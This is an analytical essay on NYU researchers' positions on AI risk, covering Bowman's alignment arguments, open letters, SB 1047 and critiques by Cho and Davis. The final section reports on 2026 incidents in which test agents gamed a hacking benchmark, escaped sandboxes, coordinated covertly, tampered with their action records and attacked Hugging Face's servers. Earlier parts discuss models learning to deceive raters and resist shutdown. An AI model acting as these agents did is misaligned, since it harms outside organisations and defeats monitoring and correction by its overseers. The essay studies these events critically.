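Some researchers hoped that stressing a model's weaknesses would discourage companies from using it harmfully. Bowman thought this could easily backfire, because a model can be useful to the company that runs it while harming other people. Suppose a researcher tells an employer that its résumé-screening software does not understand language, but the employer can see that the software sorts applications well enough. The employer will have little reason to believe the researcher's next warning, that the software discriminates by race or sex, even if that warning is true.

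Bowman was also concerned about the future. He expected progress over "many years or decades" to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation much more effective. People cannot prepare for such changes if they misjudge how capable the technology already is.

Bowman then extended the argument to catastrophic risk, whether or not his readers believed in it. If the risk was real, he wrote, NLP researchers should put safety research ahead of building larger models, and if it was not, they were in a good position to explain why. Such an explanation could free a lot of money for other purposes, since one foundation alone had already spent more than $200 million on the subject, and would make frightened regulators less likely to stifle useful work. In both cases, researchers needed an accurate account of what the systems could do.

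This is an effective way to address doubters, but it does little to show that the risk is real. Bowman said none of the arguments for catastrophic risk was conclusive, though as far as he knew all of them had "resisted straightforward attempts at falsification". Vague predictions about future machines can easily resist such attempts.

He also proposed a rule that anyone who reports a model's failure on a test should state what kind of model it was, whether it was significantly weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers try to reproduce successes and fix failures in the next generation of models.

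### The founding post of the alignment group

In 2022 Bowman went further and argued that the technology was heading somewhere dangerous. He did so in the post announcing the NYU Alignment Research Group, which NYU hosts. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress is fast. Models had matched people on most of the benchmarks that the field considered credible in 2018 or 2019, and the pace had surprised professional forecasters as well as Bowman.
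2. Much of it is unplanned. GPT-3 turned out to be good at learning a task from a few examples and at reasoning step by step, though OpenAI had designed it for neither.
3. It will probably continue. Companies can expect a larger model to have valuable new abilities before they know what those abilities, or their risks, will be.
4. People will turn capable models into agents. A model does not need long-range goals of its own for this, only the ability to write a plan, carry out the steps and revise the plan when something changes.
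5. If these agents are deep learning models like today's, nobody will understand how they reason well enough to supervise them.
6. Unless an agent's goals match human values very closely, it is likely to develop instrumental subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining power, and to pursue them by deception or force if necessary.

Bowman wrote that these risks had only two "hard requirements". The systems had to be competent enough, and they had to be too opaque for people to reliably audit or supervise their reasoning. He thought competence would plausibly follow from current trends, and that opacity was the normal result of deep learning.

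The two conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient, because a competent and opaque system would not seize power if its goals were good, as Bowman's own "unless" allows. Much therefore depends on the last step and on what kind of goals training produces, a question LeCun and Russell left open in 2019.

Bowman gave a reason to expect training to go wrong. Developers often fine-tune a model to be truthful by having people rate its answers. He expected this to teach the models of 2022 something like "try to tell the truth". But a model that understood its situation well enough might learn to say whatever its developers believe, true or not. Suppose the raters are wrong about 5% of the questions. A perfectly truthful model would get good ratings on 95% of its answers, while a model that repeated the raters' beliefs would get good ratings on all of them. Training would favor the second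 model, and the developers might not notice.

Bowman acknowledged that current models did not have such a clear picture of their situation. He found this only partly reassuring, because it also meant researchers could not yet study the problem directly.

Bowman also worried about systems that did exactly what they were told. Cheap human-level AI would let a government assign the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence agent to every citizen, and he thought that even a clumsy version could produce stable totalitarian states. Stopping all research that might lead to powerful AI would require worldwide surveillance and give up most of the benefits, so he preferred to make the systems safe. That meant finding ways to align them, persuading every capable developer to use those methods, and governing the people who run the systems. He estimated that a couple of hundred researchers were working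 on these problems, with about 0.1% as much money as others were spending to speed up AI.

### The first projects

The group chose the first task, alignment. Its main early interest was scalable oversight, including sandwiching experiments and methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers to help a person judge which is right. The members also planned to test whether a model that has learned to be truthful about easy questions stays truthful about hard ones, and to study how far a model's written reasoning can differ from what it actually does.

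In a small early study of debate, the arguments did not help on the chosen task, and adding a round of counterarguments didn't change that. In a forum comment, Bowman said the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on that task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. Several members of the group also helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers received 99 submissions and presented 11 such tasks in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023). No entry met the standard for first prize, which required a finding important enough to change how people think about scaling.

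Bowman wrote of the dozen or so founding researchers that "not everyone here will endorse everything I said above", so the post is evidence only of his own views.

### Effective altruism and the group's money

Bowman expected readers to suspect that the group was really a project of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good with money and careers. He raised the question in the founding post, along with half-joking questions about "Those Weird Rationalists", Peter Thiel, cryptocurrency and colonizing Mars.

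Bowman answered "a little, but not really" about effective altruism, and no about everything else on the list. He said that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, had inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI, and that he had then got to know people in the movement. They had drawn his attention to some of the ideas about AI, but had "no special claim on them".

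In his first answer, Bowman played down his connection to effective altruism (EA). He had described himself as "an EA AI prof" in a forum comment from about the spring of 2022. But he was right that people should judge the argument regardless of who made it first.

The group's funding also tied it to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, which counts growing that community among its causes, recommended $14,459,002 in April 2022 for alignment projects at many institutions, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The recipients included Bowman, for work on human feedback, and He He, for work on truthful AI. Open Philanthropy later changed the total on the page to $15,700,072 but still did not give individual shares. It also recommended $40,000 over three years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to support a project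 of Bowman's on data and methods for alignment research.

Bowman disclosed this money in the post and encouraged other researchers to apply for it. His opinions probably did not come from the funding, because he had circulated the underclaiming paper about six months before the April 2022 award. In that paper, he named Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the National Science Foundation as backers. When others in the field planned a contest with large prizes and a panel of insiders, he warned that it would "look pretty fishy to established researchers".

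### Is hype the larger error?

Chris Potts, Bowman's former supervisor, defended a little underclaiming when he interviewed Bowman in 2023. Potts said he often heard from people who wanted to use research software for things it could not do. He imagined somebody using a model trained on movie reviews to judge job applications, and a lawyer who wanted ChatGPT to help with contracts. He felt an urge to tell them both "No way" because doing so might prevent real harm, even though some version of their plans would probably work.

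Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to one another, and he agreed that hype in the media was real. He saw no need to exaggerate about the job applications, since researchers could already show in detail how that would go wrong. This answer is good for the job applications but weaker for the lawyer, because the honest answer there may have been that nobody knew yet, which would not stop a lawyer in a hurry. The two men's views ended up close, and Potts said that he too winced when people cited a 2017 paper to show that models cannot handle negation.

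Marcus and Davis were more worried about hype. Shortly before Bowman first circulated his paper, they published *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021) in response to a 212-page report by Stanford researchers. The researchers had announced a "sweeping paradigm shift in AI" and coined the term "foundation models." Marcus and Davis pointed out that the general approach was older than the name. In his paper, Bowman recommended the Stanford report to NLP researchers as an introduction to AI risk.

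Marcus gave a better reply to Bowman's kind of argument in a later exchange. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* noted that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in the GPT models. Marcus granted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but said the underlying problem remained. His position is legitimate, since XLNet's scores show that an error can become rarer without its cause disappearing. Bowman's rule allows this argument but requires evidence from current models. Marcus has not always supplied it, according to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post whose author later wondered whether publishing it was a good idea.

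### Is the path to power-seeking speculative?

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell objected that talk of superintelligence was speculation. That objection also applies to the last step of Bowman's argument, and Bowman had already conceded much of it. In the underclaiming paper, he called Bostrom's paper-clip example unrealistic, though he thought it illustrated a real problem.

Part of his case does not depend on power-seeking. In his statement to the Future of Life Institute, Bowman wrote that people would probably keep deploying AI in increasingly high-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that it was robust, and that this could lead to catastrophic accidents. Marcus could have written the same thing, but Bowman, unlike Marcus, also expected the systems to become much more capable.

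Other writers have argued that agents built around language models could make a catastrophe less likely. One attraction of such agents is that they can write their plans in language people can read, but the value of this depends on whether the writing reflects what the model is really doing. In later forum comments, Bowman discussed experiments in which researchers shortened or deleted a model's written reasoning before it answered. The larger the model, the less this changed the answer, so the reasoning was at least partly an explanation after the fact. He did not conclude that the reasoning was misleading, since larger models may not need the intermediate steps. But he thought the results, together with other studies, gave a "pretty discouraging picture" of ordinary written reasoning as a way to supervise AI.

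Those experiments predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing. By Bowman's rule, nobody should cite them as evidence of current systems' limits without new tests.

### Should present harms come first?

Emily Bender, whose paper on meaning Bowman had discussed, has argued with the sociologist Alex Hanna that people should focus on the harm AI already does instead of talk about the end of humanity. Potts made a related complaint that the word "alignment" does not specify whose wishes the AI should follow. He said that aligning it with the needs of future rich people would leave many losers.

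Bowman told Potts that researchers often separate technical alignment, which is about making a system do what somebody wants, from governance, which is about who that somebody should be. He was not sure the two could be separated so neatly, but he thought making systems steerable was useful whoever did the steering. He also wanted the NYU Alignment Research Group to stay in touch with people who worked on present harms. Its 2023 job advertisement, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, listed experience in AI ethics or policy as an advantage. He blamed some of the hostility between the two camps on manners, and mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's habit of treating people who disagreed with him as foolish.

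This shows that the two kinds of work are compatible, but the critics were asking which should come first. Money and researchers' time are limited, and Bowman did not say how to divide them. Researchers were still discussing the question in October 2025, when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke at a conference on language modeling. He covered harms ranging from chatbots that flatter their users to existential risk, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a report from CNTR, a Brown University center.

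### Bowman's expectations four years later

Bowman's forecasts about capability have held up well so far. In 2022, the year Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, Bowman thought another decade or so of similar progress might bring human-like language, reasoning and planning. The FrontierMath results of 2026 fit that forecast, as does METR's time-horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The METR estimate also supports his prediction about agents. His example was a system that could build an entire app from a written specification, and AI systems can now do work of that length, though not reliably. However, he did not define "human-like" precisely enough to show when a system has met that standard.

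His description of progress as accidental has held up less well. Step-by-step reasoning was a surprise in GPT-3, but developers now train models to do it, using what *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* calls "a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". Such training can still produce side effects that nobody planned.

Bowman was right about opacity at least until early 2025. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, is the most direct way to remove his second condition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review published in January 2025, described progress but also many unsolved problems, including the need for better methods.

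The evidence on power-seeking is less clear. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers during tests, which fits Bowman's warning that systems would pursue goals in ways their creators could not properly oversee. Bowman also predicted that capable systems would resist shutdown and seek power. The break-ins alone do not establish this, because an agent can break into a computer just to finish its assigned task.

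## Where NYU faculty stood on the open letters and on California's SB 1047

Bowman spoke only for himself when he warned about powerful AI, so his papers do not show how many of his colleagues agreed. Open letters are a better record of faculty views, because each has fixed wording, a date and a list of names. NYU professors signed at least three of the best-known letters about AI, but no professor seems to have signed more than one.

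### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

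The open letter raised four worries: propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilization. Marcus signed mainly because he was worried about propaganda, according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023). He feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". Before the letter's official release, a colleague had asked Marcus whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus did not think AGI was imminent, but his signature lent support to the fear that it was.

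An early list of signatories, reposted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, includes Marcus and gives his affiliation as NYU. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. It is unclear whether Bowman, Chalmers or Davis is among the more than 31,000 people who eventually signed.

Some signatories doubted the plan would work. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day but told Murray, who was writing for UC Irvine, that he had doubts about whether a real pause was possible.

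### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no probability, date or policy proposal.

At least eight people signed it as members of NYU. The list classes four of them as AI scientists: Bowman, He He, Mengye Ren and Tim Rudner, a faculty fellow. The others are Chalmers, Jeff Sebo, who directed a program on mind, ethics and policy, and the professors Anat Lechner and Joshua Lewis. Bowman, He He and Ren are also the three people NYU names as leaders of the alignment group, so their opinions are informed but hardly independent of one another.

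DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that LeCun did not sign the statement on AI extinction risk, although Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Marcus declined to sign, and Cho criticized the statement in an interview.

Chalmers's name surprised some readers. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* was glad to see him there because he had not been very vocal about the issue. But he had already defended an argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine ability once machines can improve themselves. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, quotes the argument. In outline:

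1. People can probably build systems that program better than people do.
2. Those systems can build even better programmers, which can do the same in turn.
3. Programming ability goes together with various other reasoning abilities.
4. Unless something prevents it, those abilities will therefore "explode".

The qualification in the last step matters. If every generation of machines programs 50% better than the one before, the tenth generation will be about 58 times as good as the starting point. If the gain halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, no generation will ever be more than about 2.4 times as good. Chalmers's argument does not establish which pattern is more likely, or what goals such machines would have. His signature shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not how probable he thinks it is.

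### The openness statement of autumn 2023

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. It asked governments and companies to support independent research and make it easier for new developers to enter the field. LeCun signed as a representative of Meta, without mentioning NYU. None of the first 82 of the 1,821 names is listed with an NYU affiliation.

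According to the statement, criminals can abuse open models, but they can abuse closed ones too. This comparison leaves out that a company can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both this statement and the one on extinction. The statements are compatible, since a person can fear extinction from AI and also distrust a few companies to prevent it. LeCun's signature is therefore evidence of his views on openness, but evidence that he rejects existential risk has to come from his other statements.

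### Why LeCun and Marcus disagreed about SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that applied to the most expensive AI models. In its final form, it mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and protect the model from theft;
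- be able to shut down the copies under their control;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers.

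LeCun publicly opposed SB 1047. He still wanted governments not to regulate research and development, and he thought that holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models would discourage open release. In his view, the bill was also based on an imaginary risk of extinction.

Marcus supported SB 1047 as a modest first step toward making companies responsible for what they release, though he thought amendments had weakened it. He had asked the Senate for much more regulation in 2023.

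LeCun and Marcus both doubted LLMs, but they disagreed about how much damage a limited system can do. If LLMs are a dead end, LeCun can say that the state would burden companies to prevent a disaster the models cannot cause. Marcus can say that companies are widely deploying systems they barely control, so somebody should check them.

LeCun's concern about open models was reasonable. Meta could not supervise every modified copy of a model it gave away, but under the bill it could have been responsible for copies that others had modified cheaply. His concern about research applied less to universities, because very few of them could spend $100 million on training one model.

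Marcus's support for SB 1047 only partly fits his own warnings. Chatbots that spread false accusations or help with fraud would seldom cause "critical harm" as the bill defined it, and a cheap model can do both. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

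Anthropic, Bowman's employer, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but the letter isn't evidence of Bowman's own view.

### The superintelligence statement and the record so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 70,000 people signed the statement, but it is unclear whether any of the NYU professors did.

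The table gives the position of each professor on the three earlier letters and the bill.

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Openness statement | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Spoke against it | Did not sign | Signed for Meta | Against |
| Marcus | Signed | Declined | No public stand found | For |
| Bowman | No public stand found | Signed | No public stand found | No public stand found |
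| Chalmers | No public stand found | Signed | No public stand found | No public stand found |
| He He | No public stand found | Signed | No public stand found | No public stand found |
| Ren | No public stand found | Signed | No public stand found | No public stand found |
| Cho | Did not sign | Did not sign; spoke against it | No public stand found | No public stand found |
| Davis | No public stand found | No public stand found | No public stand found | No public stand found |

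The signatures are fairly reliable. The organizers of the extinction statement confirmed them by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and the Future of Life Institute also uses email checks and staff review. A missing name is much harder to interpret, because LeCun, Marcus and Cho had different reasons for not signing the extinction statement, and Davis may never have been asked.

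Signatures also go out of date. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a 2025 commentary, suggested asking the people who signed the extinction statement in 2023 to reaffirm it because, in its author's view, many of them had since become worse on AI risk. Eight names from a university with thousands of teachers also cannot show what proportion of the faculty agreed.

### Cho's objections to extinction talk

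In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, a 2023 interview, Cho said he did not sign such letters because there were too many and people signed them too lightly. He accepted that rogue AI could be dangerous, but thought talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room".

Cho's example was the Senate hearing where Marcus and Altman testified. He had read the whole transcript and felt sad that nobody proposed anything about the immediate harms and benefits of AI. Senator Lindsey Graham raised the military use of AI, and Altman had no proposal for regulating it. Nobody discussed how AI might make healthcare better and fairer.

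Cho was right about Altman but too harsh on the hearing as a whole. Marcus described present harms and proposed rules to deal with them, and extinction hardly came up. If present harms got too little attention that day, discussion of extinction was probably not the cause.

Cho also complained about "hero scientists". He had worked with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and said he respected all three. But thousands of people had built machine learning over decades, and he disliked that the letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He also objected to effective altruism, which he thought was driving the discussion of existential risk, and said that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". The interviewer had pointed out that the Center for AI Safety got more than 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy.

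These are good reasons not to believe a warning just because a famous person gives it, but they do not show that the warning is false. Cho made little attempt to show that, and criticized the public discussion more than the idea that AI is risky. He said it was incorrect to claim either that AI would kill everyone or that it would cure everything, but he said he does not usually tell people how large he thinks the risk is, because his authority on such predictions is "not well-calibrated".

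Cho described each person's view of the future as a set of probabilities combined with a judgment of how bad each outcome would be, and thought both were subjective. For example, two people may agree that AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. One counts only people now alive, which gives about 8 million expected deaths, while the other also counts future generations and gets a far larger number. No experiment can settle which is right. But putting present harms first also depends on such judgments, so subjectivity does not favor either side.

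Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered the complaint about attention by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Marcus had made a similar point two months before the extinction statement, writing that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer but that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis. Both replies show that the larger risk need not take all the effort, but not how a committee should divide a few hours, which was closer to Cho's complaint.

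Cho preferred to show the public a "stream of successes" and teach children the basic ideas behind AI. He was spending half his time on drug design at the biotechnology company Genentech.

### Davis on "Superintelligence"

Ernest Davis wrote a more detailed critique years before the letters. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to a far more intelligent machine, which might destroy humanity while pursuing some arbitrary goal. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, praised Bostrom's survey of the routes to such a machine but found four faults in the rest of the book.

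Davis objected that Bostrom's prediction of a rapid rise in intelligence depends on treating it as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. He argued that making a machine ten times faster only saves time, because a slower one can do the same work if people are willing to wait.

Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings much more power. Bostrom had pointed to the great power humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse.

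His third objection was that Bostrom makes the machine almost omnipotent, able to outwit eight billion people who are trying to stop it.

Davis's last objection concerned ethics. He thought understanding human morality was one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine would need this understanding to manipulate people. He saw no great technical difficulty in making a machine with this understanding behave morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine cannot influence them, and forbidding it to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He claimed only that this would prevent extermination and slavery, not that it was a complete ethics.

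MIRI replied that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom had called his equations illustrations, and an AI need not be omnipotent to have a decisive advantage. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, by a writer with little connection to MIRI, argued that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book. "Omnipotence" is too strong a word for Bostrom's view, but Davis's complaint about the eight billion is close to what Bostrom suggests.

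MIRI had a better answer on speed. It argued that artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It conceded that experiments might hold them back, since a machine that needs a new particle accelerator has to wait for somebody to build it, but said that "only" saving time could still be a very large advantage.

MIRI's strongest reply was that a system can understand morality without being moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Progress in ethics is also harder to check than progress in computer vision, because people disagree about the right answers. Davis was largely right about the first half of his claim, since today's chatbots can usually explain what most people would disapprove of. Bowman raised the separate question of whether they act on that understanding when he described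 a model that learns to tell its developers what they already believe.

Davis's proposed test also has a gap. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own. But many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, one of the two things his test was meant to prevent, so the result depends on who chooses the dead people used in the test.

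He was equally confident that people could switch a machine off. Engineers could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when signaled. That might stop one robot, but not a program that had copied itself to other computers.

Davis called general AI "potentially dangerous" and wanted well-understood conventional programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research "far short of human intelligence", although he thought they would not need to affect any work in the foreseeable future. In principle, that limit is stricter than the one in the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

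## How LeCun and Marcus read the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. LeCun and Marcus had already argued for years about what AI systems might do. LeCun blamed the break-in on the people who had set up the test, while Marcus blamed both those people and the agents.

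### The July break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, without internet access or any permitted way to contact one another. OpenAI left out some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

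Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Stuck agents discovered that they could leave messages in a shared system for downloading software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. The three came from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI.

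About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials left exposed on the internet to run programs on dozens of the company's servers, and they obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

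The agents were trying to pass the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they wrote in their working notes that a second check would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They also wrote that they might find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool that check. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

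The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* described the attack on Hugging Face as one of the first known cyberattacks by a swarm of AI agents acting on their own. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI soon reported similar incidents, according to the newspaper.

### LeCun blames the sandboxes

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

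OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company has monitoring programs that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the shared download system. The staff who repaired it did not know about the message board, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

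"Horribly designed" is a little harsh, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through unknown flaws. The estimate about monitoring may be too generous, because after its investigation OpenAI used what it had learned to get better at spotting this kind of behavior. The monitors also depend on agents writing down what they are doing. At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% altered it in small experiments. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, but a later model might be.

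LeCun's claim about what the agents had been asked to do is wrong if he meant their instructions. The instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and said any other approach would fail. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

LeCun may have meant that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the rules, such as searching for hidden files, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. If so, LeCun is right, but he also concedes Russell's point from 2019 that a machine can remove an obstacle to its reward without malice.

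The incident also tests LeCun's broader view that engineers will make AI safe by learning from early failures. Park reported that LeCun repeated part of this view in Seoul on October 12, saying that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule over people. LeCun's method works only if people recognize small failures, and in this case progress was gradual enough to give OpenAI about six weeks' warning, which the company didn't use.

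### Effective altruism and Amodei

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that its followers in AI laboratories make poor decisions because of "paranoia". He described Dario Amodei as "completely deluded" and "crazy". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

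LeCun held this opinion of Amodei before the break-ins. While LeCun was still at Meta, he called Amodei deluded and suggested that Amodei might have a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder.

Effective altruism cannot explain all the alarm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and held back its largest planned training run, at significant cost to itself. Marcus was also alarmed, although only months earlier he had accused people who predict imminent AGI of feeding the hype.

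The two men also reacted differently to fear among AI workers. In September a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, Jacob Coxon, claimed that employees of both companies sincerely believed AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. LeCun said that "people are having mental issues". Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of how people at the two companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Marcus's response is more useful because Coxon had worked at both companies and outsiders can check what he says about them, although his fear does not show that extinction is likely.

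LeCun has given several explanations for what AI executives say, and they fit together poorly. In May 2026, he said of Amodei's forecasts of job losses that chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026). Warnings that frighten customers could still help a company with regulators. But an executive trying to keep out competitors need not believe his own warnings, as a deluded one would.

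### Marcus calls for a recall

Marcus had warned about agents before the break-ins. In *Moltbook won't save you* (UnHerd, February 2026), he criticized OpenClaw, a popular agent that people were giving access to their passwords and files. He expected security problems because language models make unpredictable mistakes. He was right that agents would cause serious security problems, but the July agents did their damage mostly through skill and persistence.

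Marcus gave his fullest account of the incident on August 31, in a PBS interview with Brangham and Norris. He said the systems were clearly becoming more powerful, partly because developers now make them repeat a task until they get it right. He also said that OpenAI had "really screwed up" by neglecting sandboxing and monitoring, and that cybersecurity companies were laughing at it. He and LeCun agree almost completely on this point. Marcus overstated the sandboxing problem, since OpenAI did have sandboxes, but he was right about the monitoring.

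Unlike LeCun, Marcus also finds fault with the agents. He said they were "fundamentally not actually that smart", and that a developer cannot tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand.

The agents' notes only partly support Marcus. Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds, and some stayed out of it for that reason, so they could apply the rule to their own situation. Most of them joined in anyway, which looks more like a failure of motivation than of understanding. MIRI made the same distinction in its reply to Davis. But one of OpenAI's examples does support Marcus. An agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted the word "GO", the first one took this as authorization and continued, so it knew that it needed permission but not who could give it.

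Marcus's demands grew over the autumn. On September 26, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he drew attention to an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous they were. Three days later, when technology executives met President Trump, Marcus argued that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus warned on October 5 that AI would cost human lives.

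On October 10, after The New York Times reported another incident at Anthropic, he published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market, now* (2026). He wrote that the current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them until they can be fixed, like a car with defective brakes. On November 24, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he similarly argued that how "powerful" the models are matters less than whether people can control them and whether companies let them roam the internet.

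### Two parts of one explanation

Poor containment and untrustworthy agents are not rival explanations. A break-in requires an agent that tries to get out and a sandbox that lets it, so in the simplest case:

expected break-ins = N × a × c

Here *N* is the number of test runs, *a* is the chance that an agent tries to escape, and *c* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With 10,000 runs and both chances at 1%, a company should expect one break-in. The strongest argument for LeCun's reading is that if the company makes its sandboxes ten times as secure, it should expect only 0.1 break-ins, even though its agents are no more trustworthy than before.

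The formula assumes that the runs are independent and the two chances are unrelated, and neither was true in July. The agents shared what they found, so hundreds of others could use what one agent discovered. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

Leaky sandboxes can also make agents less trustworthy. When an agent earns a reward in training by getting around a restriction, it becomes more likely to try again. OpenAI found this pattern in the training run that contributed to the research model, and unauthorized messages between agents also became more common during that run. Poor containment in the spring probably helped produce the agents that escaped in the summer.

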